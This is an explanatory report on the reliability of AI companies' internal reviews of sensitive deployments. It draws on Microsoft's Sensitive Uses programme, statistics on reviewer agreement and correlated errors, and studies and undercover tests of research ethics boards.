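# How reliable are internal company reviews of sensitive AI deployments?

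## What is an internal review of a sensitive AI use, and how does one run?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sell much of it as a general-purpose service. A customer pays for access to a language model, or for software that recognises faces or transcribes speech, and may use it for tasks the supplier never considered. Most of these tasks are harmless, but a few could lead to someone being imprisoned or killed. Governments ask for many of the riskier uses. Police forces want to identify people, and armies and intelligence agencies want to sift the information they collect.

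In an internal review, a company's own staff or board decide whether a proposed use or contract may go ahead, and whether to attach conditions. They usually decide before the customer has done anything, so they are judging a description of what the customer intends. Whether the use is legal is a separate question, since the law may allow a police force to do something that a supplier does not want to help with.

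Some requests need no new decision because the company has already ruled on that kind of use. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) separates "restricted uses", which the company's Office of Responsible AI defines in advance and limits by rule, from "sensitive uses", which staff must report to that office for extra scrutiny. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added matching restricted uses, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). A fixed list takes little work to run, and a salesperson can apply it without help. Case-by-case review, which judges each proposed use on its own facts, can treat a camera in a prison corridor differently from the same camera over a public square, but two reviewers may weigh the same facts differently.

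Before a company launches a model or product, staff conduct a release review to check whether it is safe enough to put on the market. In a use review, they decide whether a particular customer should have an existing product for a particular purpose. Software can pass a release review and still be the wrong thing to sell to a particular police force. Only the use review is relevant to whether a company can screen what governments do with its AI, but company statistics tend to combine the two.

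### Older institutions with a similar job

Hardly anyone has measured how well AI companies' reviews work. But other institutions have made roughly similar decisions for decades, and researchers have studied some of them closely.

Institutional review boards (IRBs), called research ethics committees outside the United States, decide whether a study on human subjects may start. The Common Rule, the main set of US federal regulations on such research, requires a board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and university or hospital officials cannot overrule a refusal. US law requires this review for federally funded research and for trials that support an application to sell a drug or medical device.

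Other committees review dual-use research, meaning work with good aims whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. They developed alongside institutional biosafety committees, which review laboratory work with engineered genes or dangerous organisms. Institutions that receive US National Institutes of Health funding for research with engineered genes must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution, and some experiments cannot begin without its approval. A US policy that took effect in 2015 added a separate institutional review for work on a short list of pathogens and toxins. These requirements mostly come with public funding, so they may not apply to a privately funded laboratory.

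No general law requires a company to have an ethics board. A company that sets one up picks the members (employees, outside experts or a mixture), chooses which questions to put to them and can close the board when it likes. The members can typically advise against a product or a sale, but managers decide whether to follow the advice.

Reviewers of a sensitive use at an AI company, much like an IRB, examine a proposal and try to foresee harm to people who have no part in the review. The review's legal standing, however, is closer to that of a corporate ethics board. Managers who override the reviewers may break company policy, but there is generally no equivalent of the rule that stops a university from overruling its IRB.

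### A police request at Microsoft

Microsoft has described its procedure in enough detail to follow a request through it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to governments and make these decisions under their own rules, so Microsoft's procedure is one example, not an industry standard.

Microsoft calls its review procedure the Sensitive Uses programme. According to the *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website, the programme grew out of Aether, an internal advisory committee that Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, founded in 2016 with Brad Smith, the company's president. In 2017 an Aether working group proposed criteria for deciding which uses were sensitive. The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, now runs the reviews.

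The criteria have changed little since. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company names three effects that make a use sensitive:

- a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare;
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in an industrial workplace;
- a restriction of human rights, as with computer vision in public spaces that could deter people from assembling.

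One effect is enough, whether it would come from the intended use or from misuse. The wording on Horvitz's website requires a "significant probability" of harm, whereas the 2026 wording requires only that the use or misuse be foreseeable. Many misuses are foreseeable but unlikely, so an employee who has the stricter phrase in mind would report fewer cases.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organisations, describes one request in detail. It dates from when Aether still handled the hard cases. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition to supplement its existing identity checks. It planned to use the technology to check drivers during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm who prisoners were as they moved around a facility.

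A Microsoft employee entered all three in the company's central submission tool. Microsoft trains its staff to do this, including the sellers who deal with customers. The definitions they learn cover uses by soldiers as well as police, with "life or death decisions in military" settings given as an example of a risk of harm. The procedure depends on this step, since a use that nobody reports gets no review. Teams that build systems have a second route to review. Under its Responsible AI Standard of 2022, which it has since rewritten, Microsoft told those teams to answer questions about sensitive uses in an impact assessment and to check their systems against the definitions again at least once a year.

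The tool then passed the request to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who links colleagues with the central office. Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* describes Champs as members of product, engineering and sales teams rather than full-time inspectors from headquarters. The Champ gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the team that wants the project, works through a guided assessment of the effects on individuals and society, and looks for earlier decisions on similar uses. If a past decision fits, the Champ can apply its guidance without taking the case higher.

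Relying on precedent saves a lot of work and should make decisions more consistent. But a bad early decision can also determine the outcome of similar later cases without anyone reconsidering it.

In the police case all three uses went up to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, a set of experts within Aether. The group split the request and ruled on each part separately. It turned down the traffic stops, on the ground that the technology and its surroundings were not mature enough to limit the damage when the software got a face wrong. Microsoft backs this with research showing that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often, which could lead to wrongful arrests. Staff explained the problem to the agency, and the agency dropped that part. The group let the two prison uses proceed as a proof of concept, with these conditions:

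- people, and not the software, had to keep appropriate control over the system;
- Microsoft and the agency had to set up a way to send each other feedback;
- the agency had to train the staff who would work with the system;
- the agency had to come back to Microsoft before any deployment beyond the two uses.

Microsoft first describes the traffic-stop use as checking drivers' identities, but later describes the use it refused as finding "persons of interest" during the stops. Checking a driver's identity means comparing their face with the photograph on their licence, while looking for persons of interest means comparing it with a whole list of faces, which gives the software many more chances to produce a false match. Either the reviewers learned during the assessment that the agency wanted more than the first description suggested, or Microsoft's account is imprecise. If the reviewers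 did learn this, it was the most useful thing the review did, and a reviewer who had read only the submission form would have missed it.

### How firm the refusals are

In *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct on human rights, Brad Smith describes what sounds very much like the same case. An agency wanted to run a face scan against a database of suspects "anytime they pulled anyone over", and Microsoft told it that the technology was not the answer. Smith also said Microsoft had agreed to supply face recognition to an American prison, because the setting was limited and the system would improve safety there. According to a Claims Journal (2019) article with the same title, a spokesman would not name the customers the company had turned down.

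In another account, a California police department asked for real-time face recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras on patrol. Microsoft called that use "premature" and declined, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The training page also uses the word "premature". The accounts overlap enough that all three may describe a single case, which would mean fewer known refusals than there appear to be.

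In another of Smith's examples, Microsoft declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House rated as not free, because the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. Better accuracy would not remove that objection, since a more accurate system would, if anything, suppress assembly more effectively. The objection to the traffic stops was mainly about errors, and "premature" implies that the answer could change once errors become rare. Two refusals from the same company can therefore differ in whether better technology would change the answer. An agency told that its use is "premature" has a reason to ask again in a few years.

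### Who decides now, and what they can demand

In the older procedure, a case too difficult for the working group went to the full Aether Committee, which advised Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team. The senior leaders decided novel, high-stakes cases. According to Horvitz's website, they often received a summary with several options and the trade-offs of each.

The work has since moved to a standing team of Microsoft employees in the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that the team's members have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, law, public policy, international relations and the social sciences. For harder questions, they can consult a Sensitive Uses Panel, made up of employees from the company's research, policy and engineering organisations who know about human rights, privacy and security.

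A Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, supervises the office. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales. The council holds oversight meetings quarterly, so it can hardly rule on a contract that a customer wants signed this month, and urgent disputes presumably reach senior executives by some shorter route. A committee of the board of directors oversees the whole programme.

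Reviewers can require changes to a product, as they did with Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main worry was that it would write things the radiologist's findings did not support. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and blocked drafts from being filed in a patient's record without the radiologist's sign-off. The team also gave radiologists a way to report problems, documented the tool's limits, and tested each new version with practising radiologists.

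Microsoft could build most of those conditions into the product. For example, the software will not file a draft until a radiologist signs off on it. In the prison case, Microsoft could design the system so that a guard had to confirm each match, but it depended on the agency to train the guards properly and to ask again before using the system somewhere new. A supplier's product mostly can't control what a government customer does, so conditional approval for a police force or an army will tend to rely more on the customer's promises and less on technical controls than conditional approval for a hospital.

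### How many reviews there are

Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier submissions averaged around 240 a year, so the pace has nearly doubled, to about nine a week. More than 30% of the latest year's cases concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, or similar automation in office work.

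Over the same twelve months, Microsoft also carried out a much larger number of lighter reviews, nearly 2,500 in total, before releasing generative AI products and features. In these, an employee answers a few factual questions, and a tool automatically assigns the requirements that fit the level of risk, with some quality checks on the answers.

The 2,500 are release reviews, so they are little evidence of how the company treats a government's request. The 450 Sensitive Use reviews include some of Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, and Copilot Health, which answers consumers' medical questions. Nearly 30% of the cases, or roughly 135 in the year, were custom systems for particular customers, and these most resemble the police request. Of that group, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10%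 in financial services, which leaves somewhat more than 90 cases in all other sectors. Requests from police forces, armies and intelligence agencies would be among those, but the figures don't show whether there were two or fifty.

Even that would not be a full count of military requests, because Microsoft has another procedure for them. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which deals with the Israeli Ministry of Defense's use of its services, refers to an existing "pre-contract review" for national security work. A team has reviewed that process and is changing it to make the human rights checks more effective. The summary does not describe the steps or explain how this review connects to the Sensitive Uses programme. It also mentions that Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help outside its standard commercial terms in the weeks after October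 7, 2023, approving some requests and denying others. A request from an army could therefore go to the Sensitive Uses team, the pre-contract reviewers, both, or, in an emergency, perhaps another group.

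## What would it mean for a review to be reliable?

Microsoft's reviewers handle about 450 submissions a year, but a team could get through that many and still decide the difficult ones badly. Reliability includes both consistency and accuracy, which people often confuse. Consistency is how often different reviewers, or the same reviewers at different times, decide the same case the same way. Accuracy is how often they decide correctly. Anyone can check consistency by giving the same case to two people, but checking accuracy requires knowing the correct answer.

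Two boards can agree on everything and both be wrong. Suppose both approve software that selects travellers for questioning at a border, because each has seen many similar requests and none of them embarrassed the company. Their agreement would not protect travellers from being stopped for no good reason.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors use "noise" to mean random scatter between people who should be making the same decision. Bias is a lean in one direction that those people share. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* uses criminal sentencing as the example. Judges who give very different sentences for the same crime are noisy, judges who all punish some crimes too harshly are biased, and a court system can have both problems. At an AI company, noise would mean that the outcome depends on which employee does the review. Bias might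 mean that nearly all the reviewers approve a little too readily because their employer wants the contract. Comparing reviewers will reveal noise, but not a bias they all share.

Managers tend to underestimate how much expert judgments vary. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives to estimate this variation, the median answer was 10%. The real variation can be four to five times that, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Those judgments were not ethics reviews, but companies probably have some reason to doubt that their reviewers would all decide alike until someone tests it.

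### Misses and false refusals

The miss rate is the share of unacceptable cases that reviewers approve, and the false refusal rate is the share of acceptable cases they refuse. The two need separate figures because a miss can harm people who have no part in the review, while a false refusal deprives the customer of a useful tool and the company of a sale. Reviewers who become stricter will usually approve fewer unacceptable cases but refuse more acceptable ones.

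The following example and its rates are invented. A company receives 400 requests in a year, of which it should refuse 20. Its reviewers can approve or refuse a request but cannot attach conditions. Each reviewer refuses 80% of the 20 bad requests and wrongly refuses 10% of the other 380.

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company should refuse | 16 | 4 | 20 |
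| Company should approve | 38 | 342 | 380 |
| Total | 54 | 346 | 400 |

The miss rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and the false refusal rate is 38 out of 380, or 10%. Yet only 16 of the 54 refusals are right, about 30%, because there are so many more acceptable requests than bad ones that refusing 10% of the acceptable ones produces more refusals than refusing 80% of the bad ones. A sales manager who looked back over the year would find that about seven in ten refusals were unjustified and might conclude that the reviewer was far too cautious, even though the reviewer stopped most of the bad requests.

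The overall share of correct decisions is even less useful. This reviewer gets 358 of 400 right, or 89.5%, but an employee who approved every request without reading it would get 95%.

### How much two reviewers agree

A second reviewer with the same rates might make mistakes independently of the first, meaning that knowing one erred on a given request doesn't help predict whether the other did. In that case, their expected agreement is as follows.

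- On a bad request, both refuse with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both approve with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They agree 68% of the time, or on 13.6 of the 20.
- On an acceptable request, both approve with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both refuse with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They agree 82% of the time, or on 311.6 of the 380.
- In total they agree on 325.2 of 400 requests, or 81.3%.

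Two reviewers who approve most things will agree often even if neither reads the files, so high agreement alone doesn't show that their reviews are reliable. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of a panel of doctors who judged whether past caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of doctors agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If each doctor had picked 80% of the operations at random and called them appropriate, two doctors would have agreed 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

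The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced a measure in 1960 that removes this chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In the invented example, each reviewer refuses 54 of 400 requests, which is 13.5%, and approves 86.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.135² + 0.865², or about 0.766. Kappa is (0.813 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or about 0.20.

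A well-known weakness of kappa is that it drops when one answer is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* works through a case in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Nearly all their shared answers were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. If the same number of shared answers had been split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would have been 0.77. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend Gwet's AC1, which is much less sensitive to this imbalance. AC1 is about 0.76 for the two invented reviewers, so whether they appear to agree badly or rather well depends on the statistic.

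The two reviewers refuse about 91 requests between them, but both refuse only about 17 of those. They agree on the many easy approvals but seldom on which requests to refuse. Since the review exists to stop requests that shouldn't go ahead, the low kappa describes its reliability better than the overall agreement rate does.

If a company adds a second reviewer and lets either one refuse a request, a bad request gets through only when both miss it, so expected misses fall from 4 to 0.8 (20 × 0.2 × 0.2). False refusals rise from 38 to about 72 (380 × 0.19) because an acceptable request now needs approval from both. If both must agree to refuse a request, false refusals instead fall from 38 to about 4, and misses rise from 4 to about 7.

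### Asking again

All of this assumes that a refusal is final. Suppose instead that a requester can try three independent reviewers in turn and needs only one approval. If each refuses a bad request with probability 0.8, all three refuse it with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. The request then gets through about 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single reviewer, even though each reviewer is just as careful.

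In medical research this is called "IRB shopping". In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported hearing of a few sponsors and researchers who disliked one board's review and switched to another without telling the new board. The inspector general recommended requiring them to disclose earlier reviews. According to its notice *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration considered a disclosure rule in 2002 and asked for comments. Most of the 55 commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not think it was a significant problem, and many worried about extra work and delay. The agency dropped the rule, concluding that shopping either did not occur or was not serious enough to justify one.

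The comments were fairly weak evidence, because board members can't report an earlier refusal from first-hand knowledge if nobody tells them about it. Three years later, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent one fictitious study to three boards. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told a congressional subcommittee that two boards rejected it and one approved it. A real sponsor would have needed only that one approval.

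An AI company's central office should notice most repeat requests if it keeps records and checks earlier decisions, at least when the requester describes the use in similar words. There is much less protection between companies, because a government agency that one supplier turns down can go to another, whose reviewers may never hear of the refusal. Microsoft, for example, would not name the customers it had turned down for face recognition.

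### Why real reviewers make the same mistakes

These calculations assume reviewers are more independent than they are. Two reviewers at one company share an employer that earns money from approvals and decides their promotions. They learned the same definitions in the same training and usually read the same documents, which the team that wants the contract may have helped to write. If ten reviewers had read only the first description of Microsoft's police request, all ten could have missed the search for persons of interest.

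Precedent has a similar effect over time, because a decision copied from an earlier one agrees with it but adds no evidence that the earlier one was right.

Error correlation measures how much two reviewers' mistakes coincide. It is 0 when the mistakes are independent and 1 when both reviewers make mistakes on exactly the same cases. Here is the invented example again, with correlations of 0 and 0.5.

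| Rule | Bad requests approved, correlation 0 | Acceptable requests refused, correlation 0 | Bad requests approved, correlation 0.5 | Acceptable requests refused, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 4 | 38 | 4 | 38 |
| Either of two can refuse | 0.8 | 72 | 2.4 | 55 |
| Both must refuse | 7.2 | 4 | 5.6 | 21 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' errors, a second reviewer who can refuse alone still helps, but misses fall only to 2.4, compared with 0.8 if the errors were independent. The two reviewers agree on about 91% of requests, and kappa triples, from 0.20 to 0.60. A company would be wrong to report the higher kappa as an improvement, because the second reviewer has become less useful. Correlation does help when a requester can try both reviewers, since a request is then blocked only if both refuse it. In that case, fewer bad requests get through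 when the reviewers tend to err together.

Adding reviewers does not make up for correlation between their errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. A common approximation for that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes, so at a correlation of 0.5 a committee of any size provides less information than two independent reviewers. Gaba suggests in *Question the Consensus of Experts* that ten similar experts may supply as much information as two or three independent ones.

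The best recent measurements come from AI models that judge other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave ten such judges over a thousand pairs of answers for which the better answer was already known. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models (a GPT, a Claude and a Grok) were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The equivalent number of independent judges measures how much independent evidence a panel supplies, but does not predict how often its majority will be right.

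An outside reviewer who shares the internal reviewers' professional background and reads the same file may bring less independence than the different employer implies. Studies of AI models suggest this, though the comparison with people only goes so far. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more of their errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that their strongest AI judges from different developers shared errors about as much as three from Google did. Mixing strong models with weaker ones gave much more independent evidence. Broomell and Budescu (2025), in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, trace the correlation between human judges to five factors, including overlap in the information they see. A company could reduce that overlap without hiring anyone, for example by having one reviewer talk to the customer directly.

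### When nobody knows the right answer

In the invented example, someone has already decided which 20 requests are bad. Real reviewers have no such list, and reasonable people would draw it up differently. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research subjects, faced this problem when officials asked it how to measure whether IRBs work. Boards have to weigh respect for persons, the balance of benefit and harm, and justice, which carry equal weight and sometimes conflict. The committee therefore accepted that "different IRBs may be justified in reaching differing conclusions" about the same study. If that is right, some disagreement between reviewers is not error. The same must be true when reviewers consider an intelligence agency's request for software to translate intercepted calls, which one may see as ordinary defence work and another as mass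 surveillance.

One response is to ask only whether a decision was reasonable. SACHRP suggests looking at whether a board avoids clearly wrong decisions and gives reasons when it departs from earlier ones. If critics disagree but can see the board's point of view, the board was probably reasonable. The committee admits this would be very hard to quantify.

A company could instead use its own written rules as the standard and check whether reviewers applied them properly. That is easier, but the right answer then changes with the wording of the rules. For example, the right answer for unlikely misuses may have changed when Microsoft's test moved from probable to foreseeable harm. A reviewer who correctly applied a bad rule would also pass the check.

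Even where everyone would agree on the answer afterwards, reviewers get evidence mainly from the requests they approve. A refused use never happens, at least with that supplier, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects it to an older problem in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they chose to test further.

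The invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that every bad request the reviewer approves leads to visible harm. The company then sees 346 approvals, 4 of which went wrong. It would see this if the reviewer had caught 16 of 20 bad requests, a miss rate of 20%. It would see the same record if only 4 of the 400 requests had been bad and the reviewer had refused 54 harmless ones but missed all 4 bad ones, a miss rate of 100%.

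Medical statisticians can estimate the accuracy of several tests from the pattern of agreement between them, even when none of the tests is known to be correct. Early versions of these methods assumed that the tests err independently, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring dependence can bias the estimates. Applied to reviewers who have the same employer and read the same file, these methods could easily count shared errors as evidence of good judgment.

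### What an investigator can measure instead

Much of what overseers check is a proxy for how well review boards protect people. Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes an analysis of ten tools for assessing IRBs, eight of which could not assess what happened to research participants. The tools mostly covered things like members' training and how quickly the board worked. SACHRP also worried that boards would work towards whatever overseers measured and neglect the rest. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that, after decades of federal oversight, there were no validated measures of how well the boards protect people. It suggested several approaches, including mock studies and outside audits of decisions.

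A mock study is a planted test case. An investigator writes a request that reviewers clearly ought to refuse and sends it in among the real ones. Planting acceptable requests as well lets the investigator estimate both the miss rate and the false refusal rate without waiting for harm to occur. But the cases have to be clear enough that nobody disputes the answer, so they are probably easier than the ones that matter most. A precise estimate also requires many cases. If a reviewer refuses 16 of 20 planted bad requests, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 6% to 44%. And a test that sends requests straight to reviewers cannot measure how often sales staff fail to report a sensitive request.

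Investigators can test whether boards agree by sending the same real request to several of them, without first settling on a correct answer. NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, has done this twice by giving some papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that in the 2014 test, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports the same for the 2021 test. In 2021, the two committees also reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers, so a unanimous decision by one committee doesn't guarantee that another would agree. A company that tried this would have to hide the first board's decision from the second, which could otherwise find it while searching for precedents and be influenced by it.

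If a case does have a right answer, every disagreement means that at least one reviewer is wrong. The two invented reviewers make 84 mistakes between them. When their errors are independent, they disagree on about 75 requests, so the disagreements reveal most of the mistakes. When their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they still make 84 mistakes but disagree on only about 37 requests. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum on the number of errors but no maximum. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports the same limit for AI models, since shared, consistent errors leave no contradiction to detect.

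The remaining method is to follow approved uses and count the harm. This comes closest to what people want from a review, but the count is hard to interpret. SACHRP points out that reasonable decisions will lead to some harm, because reviewers accept risks rather than eliminate them. It also notes that when harm becomes rarer, better training or greater openness may be the reason. The count also depends on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the software. A driver wrongly arrested after a false face match may have a lawyer who finds out how it happened, but a person whom an intelligence agency puts on a watch list may never learn of the match, and neither may the supplier.

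## Do research ethics boards agree with each other and catch bad studies?

Researchers have studied institutional review boards since the late 1960s, and a few have deliberately sent them bad proposals. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of US boards in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*. They found repeated evidence that boards handle the same study differently, but no study that measured how well boards protect research participants.

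*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* points to the same gap. Of the 198 papers on ethics review it covers, 74% are about administrative processes and only seven, or 4%, are about research participants. Convenience is probably part of the reason. A doctor running a trial at thirty hospitals already has to collect thirty boards' decisions and can publish a comparison of them, but finding out whether the boards were right takes a separate study. Approval speed is also easy to measure. In *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*, Nesom, Petrof and Moore asked 55 board directors 77 questions and tried to explain approval time and efficiency.

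### One study before many boards

In *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues surveyed all 42 care centres taking part in a study of the genetics of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease, about how their boards had reviewed it. Thirty-one replied, and their boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it an expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member can decide without a meeting, and 24 sent it to the full board. Fifteen wanted two to four consent forms. Ten did not require assent, meaning a child's own agreement in addition to the parents' permission.

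If two of the 31 boards were picked at random, there is about a 36% chance that they chose different kinds of review. There is about a 45% chance that they disagreed on whether to require the children's assent, and about a 52% chance that they disagreed on whether one consent form was enough. Two boards that decided by tossing coins would disagree 50% of the time, so on the last two questions the boards agreed about as often as if they had tossed coins.

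A survey like this can find boards that set different conditions, but it may miss refusals. McWilliams and colleagues wrote to centres that were already taking part, so a centre whose board had turned the study down might not have been on the list. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) has the same limit. It compares what 16 boards approved for a trial of two ways of setting a breathing machine, and all 16 belonged to institutions in the trial.

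If stricter ethics boards keep their institutions out of studies, comparisons among the institutions that join will understate how much boards disagree. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* provides some direct evidence that this matters. It compares sites that joined an international clinical study with sites that did not. At sites that joined, 82% of the boards allowed researchers to go without individual consent, against 47% at sites that stayed out. The sites that stayed out were also about twice as likely to require a legal review of the protocol, the study's full written plan (52% against 24%). However, they may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to their boards.

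Boards do sometimes agree completely. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study of hospital improvement work at 14 sites, 13 of which did their own review. Every site got approval without changes to the protocol or consent form. Such research usually places few demands on the people involved, so boards have less to disagree about. The agreement also doesn't show that the boards would have stopped a harmful study.

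### Flawed studies sent on purpose

In the early 1980s, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols to boards at 32 major universities with medical colleges. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. Twenty-two boards reviewed all three. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, their judgments varied, and a substantial number of them approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently, but were inconsistent in identifying what was wrong with them.

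These 22 boards knew they were being studied, which gave them a reason to be careful. Ten others did not take part, and boards that agree to have their judgment examined are probably not the worst ones. The result could therefore make boards in general look better than they are.

The chair of one participating board challenged the paper, denying that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent or that judging scientific design was part of their job. If the chair was right about the job, approving a badly designed study was not a mistake. But the Common Rule requires boards to make sure that researchers minimise risk by using procedures consistent with sound research design. There is a good ethical reason for this requirement, since a study that can't answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing.

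Boards still seem unsure how to assess a study's scientific merit. Kusterbeck (2025), in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, reports that Michael Wilkes of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues read the written procedures of 35 nonprofit institutions and one commercial board. The vast majority mentioned basics such as study design and recruitment, but only 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias, 57% the tools for measuring outcomes, and 10% controlling for confounders, which are other factors that could explain a result. Wilkes concluded that often nobody examines the science behind a proposed trial. The evidence is indirect, because the team read instructions and not decisions, and an experienced scientist on a board may look for confounders even if the manual doesn't mention them. Still, the gaps in the manuals are in the same areas as the mistakes that Goldman and Katz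 recorded four decades earlier.

The boards in GAO's 2009 undercover test did not know they were being tested. Kutz described how investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery and wrote a deliberately vague protocol using information from the internet. The device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators also forged a CV and a medical licence for a fictitious researcher, then sent the package to three independent boards, which are private boards outside the organisations whose research they review.

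One board asked for the results of earlier animal tests mentioned in the protocol. Another asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators could not produce convincing versions of these documents, so they withdrew. In follow-up calls, an employee of the first board called the protocol "junk". A member of the second called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said that his colleagues had voted unanimously to reject it.

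The investigators told the third board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Nobody on the board searched the agency's online database, where they would have found no such clearance. The members took the claim as proof that the device needed no further risk assessment, and the minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, received one, and voted unanimously to approve.

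With only one approval from three boards, the 95% confidence interval for the share of boards that would approve runs from about 1% to 91%. The investigators had also picked these three because their initial paperwork was lighter than that of other boards, as a dishonest company might. The test is therefore good evidence that a bad study could find a willing board, but it is a poor guide to how the average board behaves.

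None of the three boards, including the two that stopped the study, questioned the forged CV or the forged licence. Those two stopped it because they knew enough about surgical experiments to notice that the protocol described one badly. A fraudster who had that expertise, or had hired someone with it, might have got past them as well. Reviewers who work from documents can find gaps in a study's description much more easily than they can find out that the description is false.

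### Who would notice a bad board

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast responded that it had thought its members' credentials protected the system and that it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". It had looked respectable until then, having approved trials of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies and promised a "triple check" for quality on its website. After the test, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under FDA rules, and it later closed, according to GAO's 2023 report. The outside test removed a bad board, but it took place only because Congress had asked for it.

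In another part of the 2009 investigation, GAO set up its own review board, with invented officials and a mailbox for an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. The investigators registered the board with the US Department of Health and Human Services through an online form. They then named it as the reviewer when their fictitious device company applied for an assurance, which is a formal promise to follow the rules. Research organisations need one before they can receive federal money. The department approved the application too. Three employees there handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true.

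Federal inspections of boards were infrequent after the scandal. In 2023 GAO counted about 2,300 US boards, run by about 1,800 organisations. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to inspect every board once. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. Neither agency had used a risk assessment to work out how many inspections would be enough.

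The inspectors also check only whether a board follows the regulations, which it can do while making poor decisions. Neither agency had assessed how well boards' reviews protect people. Later in 2023, SACHRP, the health secretary's advisory committee, recommended that the government offer grants to work out how to measure this. Congress had first required the boards almost fifty years earlier.

### Inside the meetings

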